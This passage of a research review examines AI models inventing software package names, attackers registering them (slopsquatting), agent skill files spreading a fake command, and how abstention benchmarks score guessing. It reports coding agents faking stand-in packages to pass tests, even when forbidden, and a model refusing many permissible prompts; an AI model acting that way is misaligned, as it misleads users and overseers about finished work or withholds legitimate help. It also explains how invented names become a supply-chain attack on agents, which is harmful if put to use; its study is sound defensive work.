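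Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence of a habit. Spracklen and colleagues tried several ways of preventing models from picking improbable tokens, which should have removed many false names if they were unlucky draws. The invention rate rose slightly instead, so the false name must often be among the model's most likely continuations. For the page number of an obscure court case, by contrast, no number may be much more likely than the others. Randomness still adds errors, and at the highest temperature GPT-3.5 invented 31.8 percent of its package names.

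Safeguards that compare several answers can miss invented package names that repeat. A false name that a model gives ten times out of ten would pass a check like Agrawal and colleagues' indirect one. Direct questions worked better. Three of four models were right more than 75 percent of the time when asked whether names from their own output were valid Python packages, but the fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid.

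The repetition also complicates the view that models are trained to guess. A model that always writes the same wrong name is not choosing among several uncertain candidates. It may have learned the wrong name, and rewarding it for abstaining when unsure would help only if it also assigned some uncertainty to that name. The direct questions suggest that three of these models often could have done so. Attackers can register invented package names, a practice called slopsquatting, and the names that recur are the most useful to them.

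### Five newer models on the same prompts

In April 2026, an independent researcher put the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 replies. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), now in its fourth version, checked the names against the live registries in November. It ran two separate lookups for each name, repeated both at least 12 hours later, and counted a name as missing only if all four lookups failed to find it.

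Registries change, so Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's reply. A package registered after the model named it still counts as invented. Of the 2,464 names that reached this stage, 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the model replied, which an out-of-date list could have missed.

The table gives the mention-level rate, the share of package names in a model's output that do not exist. It includes four of the 2024 models for comparison.

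| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 test) | 5.76% | 8.65% | 6.95% |
| GPT-4 (2024 test) | 4.05% | 5.29% | 4.58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024 test) | 3.59% | 4.00% | 3.76% |
| CodeLlama 7B (2024 test) | 26.12% | 35.71% | 30.64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
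| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

Churilov concludes that the newer models match the best commercial models of 2024. The combined rates support this, but the two languages gave opposite results. In JavaScript, all five newer models invented package names less often than all three OpenAI models from 2024, but in Python none of them did better than GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. Differences of about a point may come from the method, because Churilov took names from the code itself, while most of the 2024 names came from asking the models for lists.

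The gap between open and commercial models has closed in this group, though DeepSeek V3.2 is the only open model in it. DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, far more than the open models in the 2024 test, most of which had 34 billion or fewer. Small open models, the kind that run on a laptop, do no better than in 2024. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared smaller and larger models from three families. The smaller ones invented 38 to 48 percent of their package names on average, and the larger ones 18 to 28 percent.

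Size doesn't explain everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Churilov has no explanation for it.

### When correct code looks like an invention

A Python import statement names a module, whose name can differ from that of the package containing it. For example, programmers install the image library Pillow but write `import PIL` to use it. A checker that looks up imported names in the package registry will therefore report a real package as invented whenever the registry has no package with the module's name.

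This error inflated the rates in earlier versions of Churilov's paper. Version 4 uses a published table that matches about 1,157 module names to their packages, and it no longer counts an import as invented if the table matches it to a real package. The name still counts if the model also gave it in an install command, because that command would fetch whatever was registered under that name. The correction removed between 144 and 207 mentions per model, more than any other change. It also removed 26 names from the list that every model had supposedly invented.

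The table omits rarer modules, so some correct Python code probably still counts as invention. This could explain part of Python's higher rate, but it could explain all of it only if roughly half or more of the remaining Python inventions were actually correct. Another possible cause, suggested by Churilov, is that Python package names mix single words, hyphens, underscores and dots, which gives a model more ways to form a plausible wrong name. That doesn't explain why JavaScript was worse in 2024.

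### Names that all five models invent

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These make up less than 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42 percent of the times a model wrote one. Coincidence is not a plausible explanation for this overlap, because if each model had drawn 800 names at random from the 2,282, only about 12 would have appeared on all five lists.

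Most invented names are less widely shared. In the 2024 test, 81 percent of the distinct false names appeared in only one model's output. Pairs of the newer models shared, on average, 22 percent of their combined inventions. The highest figure was 34 percent, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini.

Churilov proposes two causes for the shared names. One is common training text. If many tutorials call a package by an informal name or by its module name, every developer that collects those tutorials will train its model on the same mistake. The other is a naming habit that models extend too far. Code for Ember, a JavaScript framework, imports modules with names such as `@ember/service`, which look exactly like installable packages. Ember supplies them only inside its main package, yet models offer them for installation. (Nobody outside Ember can register a name that begins with `@ember/`.)

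More than half of the 104 names are one character away from a registered package, which fits both causes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because PyPI and npm together hold about five million names and many short strings are close to one of them.

In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), a Llama model was asked for packages that work with a weather agency's tools and listed both real and invented names. The paper attributes this to a blurred boundary between valid names and plausible ones, since the model clearly knew some of the right packages. This describes the error well but doesn't explain why different models would invent the same names.

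Shared training text does not easily explain why models invent the same package names. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company and presumably share a good deal of training text, yet they had only 17.6 percent of their invented names in common, one of the lowest figures of any pair. If shared text were the main cause, they should overlap more than models from rival companies. Searching public collections of web text would help test this explanation, because names that spread through tutorials should appear there before the models' training ended, while names that models built by analogy mostly should not.

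The prompts may have supplied some of the shared names. Llama 2 wrote half of the prompts, and some ask for code that uses a particular library. If Llama 2 got that library's name slightly wrong, all five models could have copied the mistake. The newer models did invent names more often on Llama 2's prompts, at rates of around 5 percent, compared with 2 to 3 percent on the Stack Overflow questions. Other factors, such as more specialised subjects, could also explain the difference, but researchers could easily check how many of the 104 names appear in the prompts.

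So the overlap is good evidence that many invented names have causes outside any single model. It doesn't show that one developer trained on another's output, and Churilov doesn't conclude this from the similarity between DeepSeek and GPT. It also doesn't show that the newer models repeat themselves when asked the same question twice, because each model answered each prompt only once.

Some recent evidence on repetition comes from small models. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a system that checks the packages in a Llama model's code and makes the model try again if any look false. Of 114 prompts that needed another attempt, the retry fixed only 28. The system sent the remaining failures to a larger Llama model, which failed on about 84 percent of them too. The failures were therefore persistent, though the flagged name need not have been the same each time. About half the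 names the system flagged do exist on PyPI, so these figures overstate how often the models invented a package.

### How much depends on the question

Some prompts produce hardly any invented packages. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) gave six models 189 ordinary Python tasks that use well-known libraries. After matching module names to packages, they found no invented packages in the 1,134 replies. When the same models answered 100 prompts about obscure or made-up libraries, 244 of the 600 replies contained an invented package.

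Both this study and Churilov's tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Churilov's, about 5 percent of its Python replies contained an invented name. At that rate, the 189 ordinary tasks in this study would have produced nine or ten such replies, but they produced none. Each result depends on the mix of questions, so neither is the model's true rate.

Models are especially easy to mislead when the user supplies the false name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user in a hurry asked for help with a JavaScript package that does not exist, and 16 of 17 models answered as if it did. DeepSeek V3.2 gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip. Such a name will recur across models regardless of their training data, because it comes from the user's prompt.

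Churilov's prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would probably lower the measured rates. The prompts don't cover packages from 2025 or 2026, and including those would probably raise the rates. In both tests, models invented more names on prompts about packages and questions that were popular in 2023 than on older ones. In 2024, this could be explained by training data that ended too early. The newer models have presumably seen text from 2023, so the remaining difference may depend more on how much people have written about a package than on its age.

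The choice of models also limits the result. Churilov tested one small OpenAI model, with minimal reasoning to save money, and Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. None of the five models tested could search the web or query a registry.

### Coding agents that can look a name up

Many programmers now use agents, which run commands and can discover that a package is missing. In *Slopsquatting*, written for the security company Trend Micro, Park gave 100 web-development tasks to ordinary models, then tried agents on the ten tasks that had produced the most invented names. The agents invented about half as many. Cursor, a coding tool that Park had connected to live search and documentation, invented even fewer, but still did so occasionally.

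The halving overstates how much the agents helped. Park chose the ten tasks because the ordinary models had done worst on them, and some of those errors would have disappeared on a second attempt without any agent. In the 2024 repeat test, 39 percent of invented names never reappeared.

A search tool helps only if the agent uses it. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied the addresses of software projects rather than package names. One assistant was right in 93.4 percent of runs when it searched the web and wrong in 99.1 percent when it didn't, yet it skipped the search about a third of the time.

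Software could make the check compulsory. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring a model while it writes, to eliminate invented package names altogether. Some academic search tools similarly use code to prevent citations of nonexistent papers, but monitoring package names is less secure because anyone can register an invented name, which will then pass the check.

Even a reliable answer from the registry doesn't determine what an agent does next. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) gave agents software to set up that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. The honest response was to report that the setup was impossible. In all 16 runs of one test, the agent instead wrote a stand-in for the missing package so that the software passed its tests. It still did this in 15 of 24 runs when the prompt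 explicitly forbade it.

Matter then built a simpler agent with a direct rule against stand-ins and a clear way to stop and report the problem. In 16 runs, neither of the two models tested wrote a stand-in. In one of the existing systems, the same remedy worked only after Matter replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests. The samples are small, but the results fit the view that models invent things when a task rewards a finished result more than an admission that there is none.

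## How often invented package names have been exploited

An invented package name does no harm until an attacker registers it, a tactic that security researchers fear and call slopsquatting. No published case seems to show all three things needed to prove that such an attack has succeeded: a model suggested the name before the package existed, someone registered it with malware, and a victim installed it because a model suggested it.

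### Two harmless tests and a word

In June 2023, Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, warned of this risk in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (Lanyado, 2023). Lanyado asked ChatGPT 428 programming questions, and the answers to more than 120 of them named at least one package that did not exist. One was a JavaScript package with the name of a real database, ArangoDB. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, then posed as an ordinary user and asked a similar question. ChatGPT suggested the name again, and the package ran on the test victim's machine. Because Lanyado acted as both attacker and victim, the test showed that the attack could work but not that strangers would fall for it.

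Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* described in March 2024 how models repeatedly gave instructions to install a nonexistent Python package called huggingface-cli. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command of that name, but it comes in a package with a different name. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and another under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners. In three months, huggingface-cli had more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic. A research project at the Chinese company Alibaba listed it in its installation instructions.

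DeepLearning.AI's *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure of 15,000 downloads and says it is unclear whether AI-generated code caused them. That doubt is reasonable, because anyone who knows the command might guess that the package has the same name.

People also make this kind of mistake without a model's help. *npx Confusion* (Eriksen, 2026) reports on 128 JavaScript package names that appeared in documentation and scripts although nobody had published a package under them. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered all of them, and they drew 121,539 downloads in about seven months. Three names accounted for 79 percent of the total, and each resembles a real tool whose package has a different name. The most downloaded, openapi-generator-cli, had 48,356 downloads. So the 30,000 downloads of huggingface-cli are good evidence that many people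 will install a package that shouldn't exist, but weaker evidence that they got the name from a model.

The word "slopsquatting" came later, in April 2025. Nesbitt, a software developer, says he was talking with Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, about what they might learn about invented names from registries' records of failed requests. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, and Larson suggested "slopsquatting", from "slop", a scornful term for AI output. Nesbitt's definition, which Willison (2025) quoted on April 12, requires both that a model invents the name and that "a bad actor registers it maliciously". Some later uses of the word drop the first requirement.

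### How often anyone registers an invented name

The best figures come from Churilov, who rechecked the registries in November 2026 for the 2,282 names that five models had invented in April. People had registered 25 of them, or 1.1 percent, within about six months. One contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so the share that attackers used is between 1 in 2,282 and about 1 in 100.

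The true figure is probably nearer the low end. Models invent names that sound useful, so a developer starting an ordinary project might well choose the same one. Defenders register such names too. The security engineer bermannoah offers *arangodb*, a harmless Ruby package that uses the name from Lanyado's first test and carries a notice that it could have been malicious. Churilov's study can't show whether invented names attract unusual interest, because it doesn't compare them with equally plausible names that no model had suggested.

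On April 29, Churilov sent PyPI's security team and Socket, a security company, a list of the names that all five models had invented. The next day the list went into a public code repository by mistake, and it stayed public until November 7. If publishing invented names attracts attackers, people should have registered a larger share of the published names than of the unpublished ones. They registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group.

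For the main test, Churilov compared published names with names that exactly four of the five models had invented, within groups of similar length and frequency. People had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 others. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is −6.9 to +2.5 percentage points, so Churilov concludes that publication did not raise the rate by more than 2.5 points. An increase of that size would still more than triple the starting rate of about 1 percent.

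If each of the 87 published names independently had the same chance p of being registered, the chance of seeing no registrations would be (1 − p)⁸⁷. We can use this formula to work out which values of p a sample of this size can exclude.

| True rate among published names | Chance of no registrations among 87 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 42% |
| 2% | 17% |
| 3% | 7% |
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.01% |

The result therefore rules out a surge in registrations of the published names, but the study could easily have missed a doubling of the rate. Churilov himself estimates that it could reliably detect only a jump from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent.

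Even the limit on a rush to register these names is weaker than the table suggests, because many of them were unavailable to attackers. PyPI's security team and Socket judged that outsiders could register only 53 of the 139 names on the original list. If the same share of the 87 was available, that leaves about 33 names. At a true registration rate of 5 percent, the chance of no registrations would then be 18 percent instead of 1.2 percent. Few people may have seen the list, since Churilov knows of one public copy and 20 downloads of the archive that contained it.

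Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that malicious packages had previously used. The malware came before these models' replies, so the replies can't have prompted it. Attackers may have followed the inventions of earlier models, or the models may have picked up the names from text about the malware. Attackers and models may also have arrived separately at the same mistaken version of a real package's name. Thirteen of the 23 are npm names that npm now holds itself, which should keep attackers from using them again. The other ten malicious packages are no longer on PyPI, and it is unclear whether anyone could reuse their names.

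### One invention in 237 repositories

An invented package name can spread even if a model generates it only once. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traces react-codeshift, a JavaScript package that did not exist, to a single upload on October 17, 2025. Someone had added 47 model-written "skills", files of instructions for AI agents, to a public repository, apparently without reviewing them. At least two included instructions to run react-codeshift. The name seems to combine the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

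Other people copied the files, and by the time Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories. Most were direct copies of the original. One user had put it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated the instructions into Japanese. The 237 repositories are therefore evidence of one invented name that was widely copied, not of 237 separate mistakes by models.

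Eriksen's placeholder had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for scanners and mirrors. Downloads of unused packages then usually drop to zero, but this one had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skill files. That is plausible, but download counts don't identify who made the requests, and a few people could have run the command by hand. Twelve downloads in five days is very few compared with huggingface-cli. No one was harmed, because Eriksen registered the name before an attacker did.

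The case gives some support to each explanation of fabricated references. A model invented a name instead of leaving a gap, and one person after another passed it on without trying the command. Once the name was in the files, a better model would not have helped, because an agent following their instructions would not need to invent anything.

### Attacks that go by the name

Real malware has also appeared under names that researchers call slopsquatted. In October 2025, Koi Security (2025) reported on a campaign it named PhantomRaven, with 126 malicious npm packages and more than 86,000 downloads. The packages stole passwords and access tokens from developers. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, identified 88 more. (Their company, Endor Labs, later noted a claim that a security researcher had made the packages as an experiment, but it still considered them malware.)

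Koi Security argues that the attacker chose names that AI assistants invent, and that some victims installed the packages because an AI recommended them. It published no model output to support this, and says only that an AI "might suggest" the names it gives as examples. Those are the names of real plugins for two programming tools, ESLint and Babel, without the standard prefix. Developers omit that prefix in configuration files, where both tools allow it, so a person could easily make the same mistake.

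Aikido is more careful about one of these packages, which still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Those downloads could come from AI recommendations, old documentation or other software that depends on the package. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas writes "We think so" about whether such attacks are happening, but adds that Aikido can't prove what attackers intend with the names.

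The largest campaign labelled as slopsquatting has the weakest evidence for that label. In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* described a wave of malicious packages that had reached npm within 48 hours. Its headline calls the campaign slopsquatting, but in the text the packages only "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, attributed the same wording to the OpenSourceMalware researcher Paul McCarty. A slopsquatter needs a name that models are likely to suggest, and a randomly generated name would match one only by luck.

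Other companies that examined the packages did not describe them as slopsquatting. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) concludes that the attacker automated the naming by combining a few recurring terms, such as an abbreviation for "buy now, pay later", with other words. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 789 distinct packages, all from August 5, and emphasises the many throwaway accounts behind them. Neither mentions AI suggestions, and OpenSourceMalware gives no example of a model recommending any of the names. OpenSourceMalware also links the campaign to an earlier one that also focused on Russian banks and mobile payments, so the attacker may simply have been imitating software from that industry.

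Churilov's data allow a rough check. The five models had invented 536 npm names in April, and by November people had registered only three of them. Unless npm deleted others without leaving a trace, the August campaign could have used only a few of those names, if any. The 536 are a small sample of what models might invent, but an attacker targeting the names models invent most often should have registered more of them.

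Warnings continue to come before documented cases. In July 2026, researchers disclosed a related risk called HalluSquatting. Nesbitt worries that models might suggest the names of companies' private packages, but calls this speculative and knows of no documented example.

The table applies the three-part test to the main cases.

| Case | Did a model suggest the name first? | Was there malware? | Did a model's suggestion lead to installs? |
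|---|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli | Yes | No | Unclear |
| react-codeshift | Very likely | No | Probably, a few a day |
| The malicious package among Churilov's 25 | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| PhantomRaven | Not shown | Yes | Koi Security says so, without evidence |
| npm campaign of August 2026 | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |

### What registry request logs could show

The last column is the hardest to fill in, but the registries hold some of the missing information. When someone tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the registry can record the failed request. Larson and Nesbitt were discussing these logs when they named the attack. The logs could show how often people and agents request each invented name before anyone registers it.

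A log entry shows which package name was requested but not why. Larson told The Register that it is "difficult, and likely impossible" to count the attempts caused by hallucinations unless AI companies disclose more. For example, one of Eriksen's 128 names drew 314 downloads even though no other npm package mentioned it, and Eriksen attributes those downloads to documentation alone.

A registry could also use a comparison group here, counting failed requests for a set of names that models invented and for the same number of equally plausible names that no model had suggested. If the first set drew 500 requests a day and the second drew 400, models would account for roughly 100. AI companies could refine this estimate by checking when their models started suggesting each name and whether requests rose soon afterwards.

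Registries would have to do this work themselves and publish only totals, because a list of packages that people have tried and failed to install is also a list of names an attacker would want to register. Nesbitt has heard the logs described as "toxic waste" for this reason. If npm still has its logs from 2026, it could run a useful check on just one name, the invented one that someone registered with malware. It could count the requests for that name before the package existed and the downloads before it was removed.

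## What abstention benchmarks measure and what they miss

Court decisions, reference lists and package registries show what happened after a model failed to abstain, but almost nothing about the times it did abstain, because a lawyer who gets the reply "I know of no such case" has nothing to file. Abstention benchmarks record both outcomes. Researchers ask a model thousands of questions and mark each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. If the scores predicted how models behave in real work, they would be the easiest way to tell whether models are inventing fewer references.

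### How each benchmark treats "I don't know"

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, asks short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024) included a question only if two people independently arrived at the same answer and at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. A ChatGPT model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges, as when it names the right footballer but adds that it thinks another player also scored, though it isn't sure. A reply that advises looking the answer up online counts as not attempted.

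The benchmark's single-number score, the F-score, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. The two shares reduce to one formula:

F-score = 2 × correct answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

Each additional attempt adds 1 to the bottom of the F-score fraction and, if it is right, 2 to the top. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 40 percent gains, on average, by answering any question it has more than a 20 percent chance of getting right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and say that subtracting points for wrong answers would remove this incentive.

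AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, does subtract points. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, had software write questions from authoritative sources in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. The main score is:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

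Declining earns nothing and costs nothing. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. The company also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong, which is usually much lower.

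The table applies these formulas to an invented example. A cautious model declines 30 of 100 questions. A bolder copy with the same knowledge guesses on those 30 and gets 10 right.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 20 | 30 | 58.8 | 30 | 40% |
| Bold | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60.0 | 20 | 100% |

The bold copy makes twice as many errors and still has the better F-score.

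*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) focuses on questions that nobody could properly answer as asked. For example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. The benchmark has more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, and others concern events after the model's training or depend on personal opinion. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

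AbstentionBench defines abstention broadly, counting replies that express uncertainty, add caveats or answer only part of the question. Suppose ChatGPT had told Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, that it wasn't certain but that *Varghese* seemed to support him. That reply would be wrong under SimpleQA's rules, but AbstentionBench's judge, a small Llama model that was right on about 88 percent of a hand-labelled sample, might well count it as an abstention.

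Even with stricter rules, the boundary between abstaining and answering wrongly is hard to draw. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic grader ten times on the same replies and examined those it graded inconsistently. Soft refusals were one cause. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show doesn't give a precise number. The expected answer was seven, so the reply, though it sounds modest, makes a false claim about the show. A chatbot that tells a lawyer "no court has decided this" may be making the same kind of mistake.

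Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current products, but some of the comparisons are still useful. Making a model larger had almost no effect on how well it abstained. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less, on average, than the versions without it, and often made up the missing information. In one family of open models, the final stage of post-training, which rewards answers that software can verify as correct, also reduced abstention. This result fits the view that right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess.

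### Scores in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its benchmark by dropping questions that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous ones, and net scores fell by 2 points on average (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 led at that point with 48. In the current set-up, each model answers 3,000 private questions once, without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). On the current results page, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting scores 67 and answers 79 percent of the questions correctly (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

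When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the published scores allow a rough estimate of how the two leading models' answers divide.

| Leading model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
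| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Because of rounding, the last figure could be between 51 and 63 percent. The newer leader gives far fewer wrong answers, as people who expect the problem to fade would predict, but this is because it knows more. When it doesn't know, it is at least as likely to answer wrongly as the leader of a year earlier. OpenAI's latest models are similar in this respect. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

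Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, each have a hallucination rate of 4 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's improvement over earlier models partly to fewer hallucinations. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, which is very small judging by its name, has the next lowest rate at 8 percent. But Carbon also held first place on AA-Omniscience at its launch in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A strong model can evidently answer many questions correctly and still decline most of those it can't answer.

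Whether a user should prefer such a model depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose Carbon answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. With a hallucination rate of 4 percent, it gets 2 of the other 50 wrong. Fable 5.2 gets 79 right and 12 wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Carbon scores 48. Carbon scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds 2.9 points. At a penalty of 99 points, which might suit a lawyer, both would score far below a model that declined every question and got zero.

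The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more correct answers. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one in nine of the questions it currently declines or gets partly right. It would then have 80 right, 12 wrong and 8 others per 100, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57 to 60 percent although it made no additional errors. Its score on the company's overall index would fall very slightly, even though the index gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucination. For someone interested in invented references, the number of wrong answers per 100 questions is often the better figure.

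### Benchmark questions and real requests

None of these percentages estimates how often a model errs in everyday use. Benchmark builders pick hard questions because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between models. Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions partly to remove repetition, such as 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Where they had a choice, they kept questions that leading models got wrong.

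*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) comes somewhat closer to ordinary use. Its questions on stored knowledge cover topics that many users showed an interest in, and Wikipedia supports every answer. But the benchmark includes only questions that were difficult for models, and each is a direct question with one stable answer. The questions therefore resemble real traffic in topic but not in difficulty or form.

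References also differ from such items in content. Jackson and colleagues excluded questions that depend on a particular source, such as those about publishing details or page numbers, which a model has to supply when it writes a reference. They made an exception for fields like law. One of their sample questions is which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. A lawyer might type something similar into a chatbot, but this question has exactly one right answer, while Schwartz's may have had none.

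The instructions differ too. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction to decline if unsure, while Schwartz typed "show me more cases". The GPT-6.2 models' rates of 55 and 59 percent were therefore measured with a warning that most users never give, and the models would presumably guess more without it.

### Inventions inside another task

In July 2026, the journal *PNAS* retracted a paper after someone had asked Microsoft's Copilot to format references from their PubMed identifiers and the output included invented references. A simple program could have used the identifiers to fetch the right records. A model working from memory would have to know which article goes with each number, and these numbers are as arbitrary as birthdays. Rao and Callison-Burch found few made-up details when they gave models a title and first author, but a number alone gives a model far less information.

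An honest reply would have been that Copilot could not tell which articles the numbers referred to. That would be an abstention, but the request looks like someone typing text rather than asking a question the model might fail to answer.

Abstention benchmarks test whether a model declines questions it can't answer, so they can miss fabrications in other tasks. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers, found an invented reference that had been added during editing, when a person is asking for better wording and not for a source. In a New Mexico appeal in September 2026, a summary of the trial contained four invented witnesses. Witnesses aren't references in the sense used here, but the case shows the same weakness in benchmarks. The trial record contains the facts needed for a summary, so the model only has to avoid adding anything that isn't in the record, however much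 it knows about the world.

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience would miss fabricated citations, court cases and software packages because they grade one answer to one question at a time. They do not count false details that a model adds while doing another task. AbstentionBench comes closest, since some of its questions lack information that the model then makes up, but it also tests models only by asking them questions.

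Whether a model abstains may also depend on the setting. "I don't know" is a complete answer to a standalone question, but abstaining on one of 20 citations in a brief leaves a visible gap in a document that otherwise looks finished. A model that tends to complete its tasks may be more likely to fill that gap with an invented citation, much as the coding agents in Matter's experiment wrote stand-ins for packages they couldn't obtain.

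Three incidents can't establish how common this is, and some evidence suggests it may be uncommon. Naser's models wrote no formal citations when the prompt didn't ask for references, so models don't put fake citations in everything they write. But those prompts only asked about topics and didn't include a manuscript already full of citations, where one more would look natural.

### How refusals change the ranking

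A benchmark's designers also have to choose what to divide by. Churilov counted replies that contained at least one invented package name and divided by all of a model's replies, refusals included. By this measure GPT-5.4-mini was the best of the five models, at 2.15 percent, just ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 at 2.34 percent. But GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.51 percent of the prompts and Haiku only 1.27 percent. A reply with no code can't contain an invented package, so refusals lower the rate. To remove their effect, we can divide by the share of replies that were not refusals:

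GPT-5.4-mini: 2.15 ÷ 0.6849 = 3.1 percent

Claude Haiku 4.5: 2.34 ÷ 0.9873 = 2.4 percent

The same calculation for all five models gives a new order. The last column repeats the rate per package name.

| Model | Refused | Invented name, all replies | Invented name, excluding refusals | Invented share of package names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 2.15% | 3.1% | 5.02% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 2.34% | 2.4% | 3.63% |
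| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 2.66% | 2.7% | 4.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 2.75% | 3.4% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 3.39% | 3.7% | 4.77% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks first, third or last depending on the denominator, and all three rankings are correct. A company can use the rate for all replies to estimate how many invented names to expect from a given number of prompts. Someone who has just received code from the model needs the rate that excludes refusals.

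Churilov counts a reply as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code, which includes empty replies and the single word "none". Some of GPT-5.4-mini's refusals may be abstentions, but others may just be failures to do the task, so they do not establish that the model knows its limits. The model's minimal reasoning setting may also have raised the number of refusals, inventions or both.

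The figures do show that most of the refusals were unnecessary, at least by Haiku's standard. GPT-5.4-mini refused about 12,600 prompts. Haiku refused about 500 of the nearly 40,000 prompts and wrote an invented package name in reply to about 940. Even if all of those were among the 12,600, Haiku answered more than 11,000 of the prompts that GPT-5.4-mini refused without inventing a package. (Its code may have had other faults.)

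Refusals could still have prevented some inventions if they fell mostly on the riskiest prompts. Churilov could use the existing replies to check whether the other four models invented names more often on the prompts GPT-5.4-mini refused than on those it answered. If they did, the refusals were partly well targeted, and the 3.1 percent figure would make the model's caution look less effective than it was. If there was no difference, the overall rate was low only because the model answered fewer prompts.

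### Repeated and shared errors

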